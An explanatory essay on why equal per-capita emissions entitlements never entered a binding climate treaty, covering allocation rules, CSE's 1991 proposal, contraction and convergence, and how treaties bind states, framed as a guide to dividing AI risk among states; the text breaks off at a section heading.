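# Why per-capita entitlements never entered a binding climate agreement, and what that suggests about population-based limits on AI risk

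## What a per-capita entitlement is and how climate treaties bind states

A per-capita entitlement is the amount of greenhouse gas a country may emit, based on its population. In most proposals, a country that emits less than its entitlement may sell the rest. The idea has circulated since 1991, when the Centre for Science and Environment (CSE), a research and campaigning organisation in New Delhi, argued for it in a report. Researchers and several governments have since proposed their own versions, but no climate treaty has adopted one. If governments ever agreed on a ceiling for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, they would have to decide how much of that risk each state could run, and population is one possible basis for doing so. How states have treated population in climate talks is some evidence of how they would treat it in dividing AI risk.

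### Why a limit has to be divided

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Ohio warms the planet as much as a tonne from Bihar. Warming depends on total emissions, and the carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide humanity can still emit while keeping warming below a given level. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (Kulionis, Froemelt and Pfister, 2021), a study for the Swiss environment office, puts the budget from 2020 onwards at 395 billion tonnes for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, and at 1,315 billion tonnes for 2 °C. Divided equally among the roughly 7.8 billion people then alive, the smaller budget comes to about 50 tonnes each for the rest of the century.

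Under a fixed total, once one country uses an allowance (one unit of permitted emissions), no other country can use it. Leaving the division undecided still produces one, because the countries that burn the most fuel now would use up most of the budget. A treaty can avoid deciding how to divide emissions only by setting no total, or by stating a goal without assigning shares.

States that agree to share emissions equally must still decide how large each share is. CSE's *Equity Primer* sets out two ways to calculate it, with results that differ by up to a factor of about four. Both are in tonnes of carbon (one tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide). The first divides only the emissions that the oceans and other natural sinks absorb, which at 1990 population levels gave each person 0.38 tonnes a year. CSE conceded that this was very low, since some developing countries had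 already passed it and industrialised countries would find it impossible to come down so far. The second divides the emissions compatible with a concentration of greenhouse gases that governments accept as safe. This gave 1.1 tonnes a person at 450 parts per million and 1.5 tonnes at 550 parts per million, a limit the European Union had spoken of.

### The main rules for dividing it

Under an equal per-capita allocation, each country's share of the total equals its share of the world's people:

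national share = national population ÷ world population

A per-capita entitlement rests on the idea that all human beings have an equal claim to the atmosphere. The formula needs a date for the population count. If the formula uses current population, a country gains allowances as its population grows. A fixed base year removes that effect but provides no allowances for people born later. Kulionis and colleagues mention two other variants, one using projected population and one that accounts for past use.

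Grandfathering replaces people with emissions:

national share = national emissions ÷ world emissions

It too rests on a claim of equality, but between states. Each state has the same right to use the atmosphere, and by using it acquires a right to its current level of use. Kulionis and colleagues say the rule is simple, can be applied with existing data, reflects some differences in natural conditions between countries, and makes negotiation easier. They also report the main complaint, which is that a country that overshot in the past gets a larger share because it did. CSE objected that accepting unequal emissions per person as the basis of a deal would freeze global inequality.

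A third rule assigns the burden by responsibility for past emissions. The United States has emitted about 440 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850, nearly a quarter of the world's historical total, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026), and it has about 4 per cent of the world's people. The rule is hard to apply because it requires choosing a starting year and finding the data. Kulionis and colleagues left it out of their calculations largely because of the data problem. The fourth rule is ability to pay, under which richer countries do more because they can afford to. Writers often separate these last two rules from the others because responsibility and ability to pay assign duties to cut emissions, whereas equality and acquired rights assign permission to emit.

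### An example with two countries

Suppose the world has only two countries, Corran and Maravel. Corran has 100 million people who each emit 12 tonnes a year, or 1,200 million tonnes in total. Maravel has 900 million people who each emit 2 tonnes a year, or 1,800 million tonnes in total. A treaty limits the two countries' combined emissions to 2,400 million tonnes a year, a fifth below the present 3,000 million. The table shows what each rule would give them, in millions of tonnes a year, with the difference from present emissions in brackets.

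| Rule | Corran | Maravel |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per capita | 240 (−960) | 2,160 (+360) |
| Grandfathering | 960 (−240) | 1,440 (−360) |
| Responsibility | 780 (−420) | 1,620 (−180) |
| Ability to pay | 86 (−1,114) | 2,314 (+514) |
| Half equal, half grandfathered | 600 (−600) | 1,800 (0) |

Under equal shares, everyone gets 2.4 tonnes. Corran must cut its emissions by 80 per cent or buy allowances, while Maravel could raise its emissions by a fifth and still comply. Under grandfathering, both cut their emissions by a fifth, which leaves 9.6 tonnes per person in Corran and 1.6 in Maravel.

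Each of the other rows needs an extra assumption. The responsibility row assumes that Corran caused 70 per cent of past emissions and so makes 70 per cent of the cut. Corran still gets more than three times its equal share, because the rule divides only the cut and leaves the remaining emissions distributed as they are now. The ability-to-pay row uses the formula of Kulionis and colleagues, in which a country's share rises with its number of workers and falls with the square root of output per worker. If Corran has 50 million workers producing $90,000 each and Maravel has 450 million producing $10,000 each, Corran gets less than it would under equal shares. The last row is a blend with negotiable weights. At half and half, Maravel happens to receive exactly what it emits today.

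Suppose the countries can trade allowances at $50 a tonne, and each can cut 300 million tonnes at home for less than that price. Corran then emits 900 million tonnes and Maravel 1,500 million, which meets the limit. Under equal shares, Corran is 660 million allowances short, so it pays Maravel $33 billion a year, or $330 for each Corran resident. Under grandfathering, Corran has 60 million to spare and Maravel is 60 million short, so Maravel pays Corran $3 billion a year, even though Maravel has lower emissions per person. The same power stations close and the same quantity of gas reaches the atmosphere under either rule, but the choice of rule determines who owns 720 million allowances, worth $36 billion a year.

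Maravel never needed 360 million of the 660 million allowances it sells under equal shares, so it can sell them without any effort. Negotiators call such surpluses hot air. CSE answered that countries could restrict sales to emissions they had actually avoided, by saving energy or switching to carbon-free sources. Maravel could then sell only 300 million allowances, for $15 billion at the same price, and Corran would have to cut much more at home.

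### Three treaties in outline

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in May 1992, and it took effect in March 1994. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate, but it gives no figure for that level (United Nations, 1992). All parties must compile inventories of their emissions and draw up programmes to limit them. The industrialised and former communist countries listed in the treaty's first annex (Annex I countries) must also adopt policies to limit emissions and report on them, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels. The richest of these countries must help pay for action in developing countries. This division of duties rests on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which means that every state must act, but not all to the same degree.

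The Kyoto Protocol supplemented the convention by giving most Annex I countries a binding emissions limit for a set period. Each limit was a percentage of the country's own past emissions, and countries with limits could trade allowances. Developing countries received no limits. Delegates adopted the protocol on 11 December 1997, and it came into force on 16 February 2005 (United Nations Treaty Series, 1997).

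The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* of December 2015 covers both rich and poor countries but lets each set its own targets. Its parties aim to hold warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C. Under Article 4, each must submit a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years, and each new plan is to go further than the last. No article divides a carbon budget among the parties. The committee that oversees compliance must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way.

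### How a text comes to bind a state

Delegates first have to adopt a text, and in the climate talks they do so by consensus. Other UN environmental treaties mostly allow a vote as a last resort. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, explains why the climate regime does not. The draft rules of procedure for the first Conference of the Parties, the regime's governing meeting, in Berlin in 1995, included a two-thirds vote. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters opposed it, advised by American lobbyists tied to fossil fuel interests, while the United States and some European countries insisted on consensus for decisions about money. The 1992 convention required the parties to adopt the rules by consensus, so they could not settle the dispute by a vote. The conference has applied the draft rules ever since, except draft rule 42, "Voting",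 according to an official UNFCCC document.

Consensus generally means that no country states an objection. It is looser than unanimity, and the chair has much discretion in deciding whether it has been reached. In 2010 the Mexican president of the Cancún conference overruled Bolivia, and in 2012 the Qatari president in Doha ignored Russia's request to speak. But in 2009 objections from six countries prevented formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord. Depledge concludes that requiring consensus has diluted or postponed countless decisions, though it did not stop Kyoto or Paris.

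The need for each state's consent is a greater obstacle to a per-capita rule than the need for consensus. Parties can amend the 1992 convention by a three-quarters vote when efforts at consensus fail, and developing countries alone could come close to that threshold. But an amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties have accepted it, and only for those that have. If the parties voted to give Corran an allowance of 2.4 tonnes a person, the allowance would bind Corran only if it accepted the amendment.

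States give that agreement through ratification, a formal consent to be bound that usually follows approval at home. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. According to AP, the Senate ratified the 1992 convention unanimously, and Presidents Obama and Biden relied on that vote to join the Paris Agreement without a new one. A treaty also needs a minimum number of ratifications before it binds anyone. The convention required fifty, and Paris required at least 55 parties that together account for at least 55 per cent of world emissions. Each state has one vote regardless of its population, and the thresholds depend only on the number of states and their emissions.

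States can also leave, after a waiting period and a year's notice. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026 (*US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The same month, it began to withdraw from the 1992 convention.

### Duties, principles and pledges

Not every provision of a treaty binds the states that ratify it. The Paris Agreement is a treaty in international law, but it mixes mandatory and non-mandatory provisions (Bodansky, 2016, *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*). Whether a provision is mandatory depends largely on its verb. "Shall" normally creates a duty, so a party to the Paris Agreement that submitted no plan would be in breach. "Should" normally expresses a principle or an expectation, as in the 1992 convention, under which the parties "should" protect the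 climate "on the basis of equity". Delegates take the difference seriously. According to Bodansky, the last issue they settled in Paris was a "shall" that had entered the text by mistake in place of "should".

Each government chooses the number it pledges in its nationally determined contribution, and missing that number does not by itself breach the treaty. The agreement does require parties to pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" their plans, and lawyers disagree about how strong a duty this creates. The article *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change* contrasts Bodansky, who reads the phrase as an aim, with the legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani, who finds a binding obligation to make the effort.

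A per-capita entitlement has entered a binding agreement only if a treaty assigns a quantity because of population. If two countries had the same emissions and income but one had twice as many people, the treaty would have to give that one more. A preamble that mentions emissions per person fails this test because it assigns nothing, and a duty to respect equity fails because it leaves the amount open. A government's use of its population to defend a pledge it chose for itself also fails. A limit based on past emissions would fail even if it happened to be equal per head, because population did not determine it. A blended formula like the one in the last row of the table would pass, even with a small weight on population.

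## The 1991 proposal from India's Centre for Science and Environment

CSE's proposal grew out of a dispute over emissions statistics. In 1990 the World Resources Institute (WRI), a private research group in Washington, published *World Resources 1990-91*, a reference book prepared with two United Nations agencies that ranked countries by their net contribution to the build-up of greenhouse gases. The United States came first, but Brazil came third, China fourth and India fifth, and WRI concluded that developing countries caused nearly half the problem. Anil Agarwal, CSE's director, and his colleague Sunita Narain replied in January 1991 with *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. They called the ranking "environmental colonialism" and expected the United States to use it in the coming negotiations on a climate convention. Garton's press report on the study, *Greenhouse*, quotes Agarwal as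 saying, "The exercise of blaming developing countries has already begun".

### How WRI credited the sinks

Oceans, forests and soils absorb part of what people emit, and the rest builds up in the air. By WRI's figures, people released 8,500 million tonnes of carbon a year as carbon dioxide, of which natural sinks absorbed 4,800 million and 3,700 million stayed in the atmosphere. Chemical reactions in the air, with some help from soils, removed 212 million of the 255 million tonnes of methane. Anyone who ranks countries by their contribution to the build-up has to decide whose emissions the sinks removed. This can't be measured, because the gases mix in the atmosphere.

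WRI discounted every country's emissions of a gas by the same proportion. India produced 12 per cent of the world's methane, so WRI held it responsible for 12 per cent of the methane that accumulated. In effect this grandfathered the sinks, crediting them to countries in proportion to their emissions. Agarwal and Narain calculated that the United States received credit for 2,519 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and India for 604 million, although India had 3.4 times as many people.

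WRI's method had some merit, because it treated every tonne alike wherever it came from, which fits the physics. WRI's president, James Gustave Speth, accepted that industrial countries were largely responsible for the problem, but he warned of a "tragic stalemate" if developing countries pressed the point too far. He calculated that if China and India alone rose to the world average per person, global emissions would increase by 28 per cent. But treating all tonnes alike is a rule for dividing the sinks, and Agarwal and Narain attacked that rule.

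Agarwal and Narain also disputed WRI's deforestation data. For Brazil, WRI had used the 8 million hectares of Amazon forest lost in 1987 as the average for the decade. WRI acknowledged that 1987 might have been abnormal, since landholders were rushing to claim tax credits for clearing land before the credits ended. A ten-year survey put the average at 1.7 million hectares. Using an average for 1978 to 1988, Agarwal and Narain lowered the estimate of Brazil's carbon dioxide emissions from about 1,200 to 380 million tonnes of carbon. For India, WRI assumed a loss of 1.5 million hectares a year, while a satellite survey by the Indian government had found 47,500, a figure that Agarwal and Narain admitted might be too low. They still used WRI's emissions data for their main calculation, so the difference between the two rankings comes entirely from how each divides the sinks.

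### The five steps

The method is short enough to give in full:

1. Divide the natural sinks for carbon dioxide and methane among countries by population. Each country's share is its "permissible emissions". Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant gases that also damage the ozone layer, have no natural sink, so no country gets an allowance for them.
2. Compare each country's actual emissions of the two gases with its permissible emissions.
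3. Pool the allowances that low emitters leave unused, and hand them to the countries over their limit, in proportion to population.
4. Subtract these transferred allowances from each country's excess. What remains is its net emissions of each gas.
5. Add the country's CFCs.

The table shows these steps for India and the United States. The figures are in millions of tonnes of carbon equivalent a year. This unit measures each gas by the amount of carbon, emitted as carbon dioxide, that would cause the same warming.

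| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 16.18% | 4.73% |
| Permissible carbon dioxide | 777 | 227 |
| Actual carbon dioxide | 295 | 1,228 |
| Carbon dioxide allowances received | 0 | 192 |
| **Net carbon dioxide** | **0** | **809** |
| Permissible methane | 647 | 189 |
| Actual methane | 577 | 790 |
| Methane allowances received | 0 | 228 |
| **Net methane** | **0** | **373** |
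| CFCs | 0.7 | 350 |
| **Net total, CSE** | **0.7** | **1,532** |
| Net total, WRI | 230 | 1,000 |

Spread over the 5.27 billion people of 1990, the carbon dioxide sink came to about 0.91 tonnes of carbon each. The average Indian emitted 0.35 tonnes and left the rest unused. The average American emitted 4.93 tonnes, of which the first 0.91 fell within the American share and another 0.77 used space that low emitters had left free. The remaining 3.25 tonnes counted as a net addition to the atmosphere. (One of the report's appendices gives American net carbon dioxide as 1,193 million tonnes, apparently because someone added the transferred allowances instead of subtracting them. The total of 1,532 uses the correct 809.)

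Step three favoured high emitters. Without it, the American total would have been 1,952. The step also eliminated France's carbon dioxide excess of 43 million tonnes, and France and Italy dropped out of the top fifteen.

Some poor countries did badly. Brazil rose from 610 to 1,017 and took second place, because an equal share of the sinks covered little of the emissions that WRI attributed to its burning forests. Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Myanmar and Laos were also in the top fifteen because of deforestation. The industrialised countries' share of the total rose from 53 to 67 per cent, or to nearly 79 per cent with the lower estimate for Brazil. Agarwal and Narain added that one American's net emissions equalled those of 8,150 Indians. Their own tables give roughly 7,500, and either ratio means little because India's net figure consists only of its 0.7 million tonnes of CFCs.

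A more serious problem is that the sink of 4,800 million tonnes is only a remainder, calculated by subtracting the carbon dioxide that stays in the air from estimated human emissions. If Brazil burned less forest than WRI assumed, human emissions were lower and the sinks must have absorbed less. Agarwal and Narain overlooked this. Their revised percentages show that they subtracted 820 million tonnes from Brazil's emissions but left the sink unchanged, so the countries' net emissions no longer add up to the build-up WRI reported. Had they reduced the sink to match, India's permissible carbon dioxide emissions would have fallen from 777 to about 640 million tonnes. That is still more than twice what India emitted, so India would have remained well within its allowance, but the American excess would have been larger.

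### Sales, fines and a climate fund

Agarwal and Narain then proposed a policy based on their accounts. The permissible emissions from step one would become tradable quotas, and low emitters would sell their surplus at a fixed price. Countries would pay fines at a higher rate for emissions beyond their quotas, and the money would go to a Global Climate Protection Fund. The fund would help countries harmed by climate change and pay for technology to cut emissions.

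They took the $15 price from a study for the Dutch government by the International Project for Sustainable Energy Paths (IPSEP), a research group in California. IPSEP estimated that this would have equalled a rise of about 10 per cent in the 1986 price of crude oil. The CSE report misprints the charge as $15 per 1,000 tonnes of carbon. At that rate, the 420 million tonnes of allowances the United States would be buying would cost $6.3 million, but the report gives $6.3 billion, which is $15 per tonne. The same error appears in one table's figure for the fine, which the text correctly gives as $25 a tonne.

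India had 552 million tonnes to sell and would have earned about $8.3 billion a year, roughly half of its annual investment in electricity at the time. China would have earned $11.3 billion, and the twenty largest sellers together almost $30 billion. The United States would have paid $6.3 billion to the sellers and $38.3 billion in fines, a total of about $179 per resident. Fifteen industrialised and oil-rich countries would have paid about $90 billion a year into the fund.

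These prices give both kinds of country a reason to emit less. India loses $15 for each extra tonne it emits, because it has one less tonne to sell, and the United States saves a $25 fine for each tonne it avoids. However, the scheme puts no ceiling on emissions, since a country willing to pay the fine can emit as much as it likes. The sums also leave out any response to the prices, and the fund would shrink if the fines worked.

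CSE also applied its rule unevenly. Its list of countries that would pay omits Brazil, which was second in its own ranking. At the same rates, Brazil would have owed about $25 billion in fines and $2.5 billion for allowances. Charging Brazil such sums while paying India and China would have split the developing countries, regardless of whether rich countries agreed to transfers on this scale.

### The case for equal shares

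The moral argument depends very little on the exact size of the sink. Nobody made the oceans or the air, so nobody can claim them as their own work. They can absorb only a limited amount of emissions, and if some people get a larger share, some difference between people must justify it. Past use is a poor justification because its fairness is what is in dispute. A person born in Bihar has done nothing to earn a smaller claim than a person born in Ohio. Agarwal and Narain held that all human beings "ought to be valued equally" and that each should therefore have an equal share of the sinks.

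The money India receives would therefore be a payment rather than aid, owed by countries that use more than their own share and so use part of India's. This is a stronger position than an appeal for help, which donors can refuse. Agarwal and Narain had watched the United States resist paying into a fund for the ozone layer until European governments pressed it, and they wanted payments that didn't depend on goodwill.

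Agarwal and Narain were not the first to argue for equal shares. The International Project for Sustainable Energy Paths had already proposed dividing a carbon budget by population. Its study set a global budget of 300 billion tonnes of carbon for 1985 to 2100 and found that the industrialised countries, at their existing rate of emissions, would use up their share before the end of the 1990s. If emissions were counted from 1950, they had used it up by 1986. Agarwal and Narain complained that the press ignored this study while the World Resources Institute's ranking was reported worldwide.

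Agarwal and Narain's second argument was that emissions should be judged by their purpose. WRI's tables counted methane from a West Bengal farmer's draught cattle and flooded rice field alongside carbon dioxide from a large American car. They called the first "survival emissions" and the second "luxury emissions", and asked how anyone could equate them. The farmer would go hungry without the rice and the cattle, whereas the driver could buy a smaller car. Even readers who doubt that everyone has an equal claim to the ocean's capacity to absorb carbon may well agree that food should come before driving.

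The two arguments support different rules, though. A duty to protect survival emissions is satisfied once everyone has enough, and it doesn't determine how to divide the rest. Equal division takes no account of need, and in a cold country an equal share might be too small to live on. *Sharing the emission budget*, a study of principles for dividing emissions, also keeps the two apart, deriving equal per-capita shares from equality and listing sufficiency as a separate pattern. In 1991 the distinction hardly mattered in practice, because most poor people emitted less than an equal share and both arguments favoured them. But CSE's five steps implement only equal division. The calculation does not distinguish emissions from growing rice from emissions from driving cars, and it counts a tonne of methane the same wherever it comes from.

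### Whether a sink can belong to everyone

The journal *Global Environmental Change* invited comments on the dispute, and in October 1992 the Indian magazine *Down To Earth* printed excerpts from five of them. Jodha (1992), in *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, was largely sympathetic and concluded that scientists in poor countries could do little to participate effectively without access to the data and methods. Zhao Songqiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences agreed that nobody should restrict survival emissions, but he thought "environmental colonialism" was too strong a term and that WRI was sincere when it spoke of one world.

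The harshest criticism came from Harold Brookfield of the Australian National University. He accepted that the burden of cutting emissions fell on rich countries for the time being, and he agreed that the tropical deforestation figures were too weak to support WRI's use of them. But he thought the proposal's "basic flaw" was that it divided natural sinks by population, which he considered quite unrelated to them, and he noted that this favored countries with growing populations. He suggested that excusing poor countries until the worst polluters had reformed was like letting household burglars go free until the police had dealt with corporate fraud. His main example of the danger was China, whose emissions would pass the American level of the time early in the twenty-first century if its fossil fuel use per person merely doubled.

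The analogy does not quite fit the scheme. A burglar has no right to anything in the house, whereas on CSE's premise India was using less than it owned. The scheme also did not excuse China permanently, because if China burned more coal, it would first lose its sales income and then start paying. Brookfield's first objection is harder to answer because it denies the premise that the number of people in India should determine who owns carbon uptake in the Southern Ocean.

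Daniel Théry, of a French environmental research centre, came close to an answer in the same debate. He argued that if governments use an index to decide who must cut emissions, it has to take population into account. Although population does not affect how much carbon the ocean absorbs, it determines how many people have a claim on that absorption. He also wanted WRI to drop its index, partly for technical reasons. Atmospheric methane concentrations had fallen in 1968 and again between 1974 and 1978, probably through natural causes. In those years there was no build-up to share out, so the index could not be calculated.

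The land sinks also raise a problem of ownership, because forests stand on national territory, while the open ocean may belong to nobody or to everybody. Agarwal and Narain wrote that one would ideally credit each nation with its own forests, vegetation and soils, and then give it a fair share of the ocean and the lower atmosphere, the "common heritage of humankind". They pooled all the sinks instead, at a time when scientists were not yet sure that the land sinks existed, let alone how large they were.

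The proposal cites an estimate that the oceans absorbed between 1,200 and 2,800 million tonnes of carbon a year. If countries shared out only this amount by population, India's share would be between 194 and 453 million tonnes. India emitted 295 million, so at the low end it would exceed its limit, before any credit for its own forests and soils. China emitted 596 million tonnes, which would be within its share only at the very top of the range. The United States would exceed its share at least nine times over, so the contrast between rich and poor countries remains. The claim that India and China bear no responsibility for "even a single kg" of the build-up holds only if countries pool their forests and soils along with the oceans.

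Later science has also weakened the idea of a harmless annual allowance. *Cumulative Carbon and Just Allocation of the Carbon Commons* (2013) notes that carbon dioxide makes the ocean more acidic when it dissolves, so an emission can do damage even if it is absorbed. The paper also rejects treating methane as equivalent to carbon dioxide, because methane lasts only about twelve years in the air. CSE, following WRI, had added the two gases together. If the scheme covered carbon dioxide alone, India would keep $7.2 billion of its $8.3 billion, while China would drop from $11.3 billion to $6.6 billion. Neither point undermines the principle of equal shares, because governments could apply it to a carbon budget as easily as to a yearly sink.

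### Justice between states, and emissions among other goods

Philosophers and economists who took up the proposal mostly left the sinks aside and asked whether any general theory of justice supports equal shares. In *The equitable international allocation of tradable carbon emission permits*, Beckerman and Pasek (1995) doubted that fairness could play much part in the negotiations, because theories of distributive justice offer very little guidance on distribution between sovereign states. To the extent that such principles applied, they thought, these would favour letting an international agency sell or lease some of the permits and spend the proceeds. Governments would then not receive all the permits for free, whatever the size of their populations.

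Agarwal and Narain could reply that they claimed equality for people, not states, and that each state only held its allowance on its people's behalf. But the money would go to governments, and the scheme lets each government decide what its poorest citizens get. This is awkward for a proposal based on the equal worth of individuals.

Margalioth and Rudich, in *Close Examination of the Principle of Global Per-Capita Allocation*, concede that equal shares have intuitive appeal but deny that any general moral principle lies behind it. They argue that the question belongs to theories of global distributive justice, which can give only very limited help. This weakens the claim that equal shares are morally required, but it weakens the case for grandfathering just as much, since grandfathering has no better foundation. Negotiators still have to divide the total somehow.

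The most discussed objection is about scope. In *Just Emissions*, Caney distinguishes "isolationist" views, which decide the distribution of emission rights on its own, from "integrationist" views, which decide it together with the distribution of other goods. He rejects four arguments for equal per-capita shares and then challenges isolationism in general. He is discussing permits rather than emissions, and since he favours trading, he does not assume that people with equal permits would emit equal amounts. Pointing out that a Canadian with a large heating bill could buy more permits therefore does not answer his objection.

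Integrationists hold that people want warmth, food, transport and light, and that emissions matter only as one means of getting them. If two villages have equal allowances, but one has a hydroelectric dam and good land and the other has neither, someone who cares about equality should care about how well the villagers live. They would give more to the second village, either in allowances or in something else. Most egalitarian theories likewise compare people's total resources or well-being, not each item separately. Nobody proposes that every country should have an equal amount of copper per person, so advocates of equal carbon allowances need to explain why carbon is different. An integrationist could well give poor countries more than CSE asked for, so the objection is of little help to rich countries.

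*Isolationism and the Equal per Capita View* (2020) addresses the objection that equal shares rely on isolationism, which means treating emission permits separately from development, poverty and trade. Critics say isolationism has implausible consequences, which makes equal shares implausible too. The paper argues that some of these consequences do not follow from isolationism and that the others have no bearing on whether it is plausible. Dividing one good equally does not forbid correcting inequality in others, so a government can accept equal allowances and still owe a poorer village a school or a road. The paper concludes that isolationism and equal shares should both remain in use as possible guides to action, and that keeping them could help climate negotiations.

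None of this explains why emissions should be divided equally when other goods are not. The most convincing reason is that delegates to a climate conference can allocate emissions but have no power to redistribute land, savings or copper. If they waited for a just distribution of everything else, they would have no agreement to sign. That is a reason to settle emissions separately, but it does not by itself favour population over any other basis. The argument for population has to rest on the claim that nobody has a better right to the carbon sinks than anyone else.

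## Contraction and convergence, the Global Commons Institute's proposal

Agarwal and Narain wanted every country to hold its equal per-capita share immediately, which by their own figures would have cost the United States about $45 billion a year. Aubrey Meyer shared their goal but allowed several decades to reach it. He ran the Global Commons Institute (GCI), a poorly funded campaigning organisation in London, and called his scheme contraction and convergence. Governments agree on a path of falling world emissions (the contraction), and each country's entitlement per person moves from its present level to a common one by an agreed date (the convergence). After that date, entitlements per person stay equal and fall with the world total.

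### How Meyer came to it

The Global Commons Institute's 1998 paper *The Kyoto Protocol and the Emergence of "Contraction and Convergence"* presents the scheme as a way out of a deadlock that began at the first negotiating session in 1991. The United States then had about 4 per cent of the world's people, 25 per cent of its carbon dioxide emissions and a similar share of its economic output. India had about 15 per cent of the people and 3 per cent of the emissions and output. The United States favoured flat-rate cuts from shares based on output, while India wanted shares based on population. The World Bank compared the two approaches in 1992. By the institute's account, the Bank thought shares based on output more feasible because equal per-person shares counted from 1950 left the developed countries with a negative entitlement.

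Meyer proposed to start with shares based on output and finish with shares based on population, which GCI's 1998 example reaches in 2030. Most later descriptions start with present emissions instead. This makes little difference for the United States and India, but it gives a larger starting share to a country such as China, which burned a lot of coal for each dollar it produced.

Meyer dated the proposal to 1990 in a 2005 openDemocracy article, but GCI worked out its formal model only after governments had agreed the 1992 convention. Meyer's authorship is less in doubt, since the BBC also credited him with pioneering the idea.

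### What negotiators would have to decide

The scheme leaves open how fast world emissions fall, which depends on the concentration of greenhouse gases that governments will accept. In 2000 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an expert body that advised the British government, calculated the cuts the United Kingdom would have to make, in a passage GCI reprinted in *Statements by Organisations*. With convergence in 2050, a limit of 550 parts per million would require Britain to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by almost 60 per cent by 2050 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Even a limit of 1,000 parts per million would require a cut of about 40 per cent by 2050.

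The other choice is the convergence year, which decides how the agreed total is split. The Garnaut Climate Change Review, in *C&C in Garnaut Report*, called it "the main equity lever" because a later date favours countries that start above the world average per person at the expense of those that start below it. Meyer had views on both choices but refused to build them into the scheme. In openDemocracy's *The only game in town* he wrote that GCI's job was to show negotiators what their options would mean, and that the model would calculate immediate convergence if they asked for it. This made the idea easy to support, because a government could favour it in principle while intending a date so late that little would change for a generation.

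### The formula and an example

The simplest version moves each country's share in a straight line:

weight = (year − base year) ÷ (convergence year − base year)

share = (1 − weight) × share of world emissions in the base year + weight × share of world population

entitlement = share × world total for that year

The weight sets how much population influences the result. It rises from 0 in the base year to 1 in the convergence year and stays there. *Convergence formula* expresses the linear rule as a yearly step: with ten years left, a country closes a tenth of the gap between its present share and its population share, with nine years left a ninth, and so on. GCI also used an exponential version. *Resource Sharing Models* explains that this version has an extra parameter, and that raising it shifts more of the change towards the end of the period. A treaty with either formula would contain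 a per-capita entitlement almost from the start, although past emissions would decide most of the allocation for years.

In the earlier example of Corran and Maravel, Corran has 40 per cent of their combined emissions and 10 per cent of their people. Suppose they agree to cut their combined emissions in a straight line from 3,000 million tonnes in 2000 to 1,500 million in 2050, and choose 2050 as the convergence year. Corran's population stays at 100 million and Maravel's at 900 million.

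- In 2000 the weight is 0. Corran may emit 1,200 million tonnes and Maravel 1,800 million, exactly what they emit already.
- In 2025 the weight is 0.5. Corran's share is halfway between 40 and 10 per cent, which is 25 per cent. The total is now 2,250 million tonnes, so Corran gets 562.5 million (5.6 tonnes a person) and Maravel 1,687.5 million (1.9 tonnes).
- In 2050 the weight is 1. Corran gets 10 per cent of 1,500 million tonnes, Maravel gets the rest, and everyone has 1.5 tonnes.

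The next table keeps the same falling total and changes only the convergence year.

| Country and convergence year | Tonnes per person, 2000 | 2025 | 2050 | Country's total, 2000–2050 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corran, 2025 | 12.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 21.6 |
| Corran, 2050 | 12.0 | 5.6 | 1.5 | 30.0 |
| Corran, 2100 | 12.0 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 37.5 |
| Maravel, 2025 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 90.9 |
| Maravel, 2050 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 82.5 |
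| Maravel, 2100 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |

Moving the convergence date forward from 2050 to 2025 shifts 8.4 billion tonnes of emission entitlements from Corran to Maravel, worth about $420 billion at $50 a tonne. Delaying it from 2050 to 2100 shifts 7.5 billion tonnes from Maravel to Corran. Maravel's entitlement per person rises above its starting level only with the 2025 date, because with the later dates the world total shrinks at least as fast as Maravel's share grows.

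Graßl, Kokott and colleagues (2003) found much the same in *Climate Protection Strategies for the 21st Century*, for which they modelled eleven world regions for the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU). Convergence in 2100 left many developing countries almost no room to increase their emissions per person, while convergence in 2050 gave South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa much more. The date did not affect the overall cost of cutting emissions, provided countries could trade allowances.

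### Fixing a population base year

The formula uses each year's population, so critics objected that it rewards population growth. In reply, GCI added a population base year to its model, a date after which changes in a country's population no longer affect its entitlement. The user can set it anywhere from 2000 to 2050.

Suppose Maravel grows to 1,300 million people by 2050 while Corran stays at 100 million. With no base year, everyone in both countries gets 1.07 tonnes in 2050, so Corran's entitlement is 107 million tonnes instead of 150 million, a loss of more than a quarter. With a base year of 2000, Corran keeps its 150 million tonnes, or 1.5 tonnes a person, and Maravel's 1,300 million people share 1,350 million tonnes, or 1.04 tonnes each.

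The objection was never strong as a claim about incentives. Maravel's entitlement per person falls as its population grows, and its government gains only if a new citizen emits less than the allowance that person adds. At $50 a tonne, even a full 1.5 tonnes is worth $75 a year, far less than it costs to feed and school a child. The objection is stronger as a complaint about fairness between countries, because Corran loses allowances through no act of its own. Fixing populations at a base year answers that complaint completely, but it gives up the principle of equal entitlements per person. The people of Corran end up with 44 per cent more each than the people of Maravel, because Maravel's entitlement doesn't count the 400 million people it has gained since the base year.

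Setting the base year late, say in 2050, avoids most of this unfairness, but population growth then counts in full until that year, so the objection stands for half a century. The scheme's supporters never agreed on a cut-off. The Royal Commission thought one would probably be necessary and used 2050 in its calculations. Graßl and colleagues rejected one, arguing that it would interfere severely in the policies of fast-growing countries. The issue does not always divide rich countries from poor ones. An opinion piece in Crikey, an Australian news outlet, accused the economist Ross Garnaut of using Australia's high projected population growth to argue for slow cuts there.

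### Who endorsed it, and what they committed to

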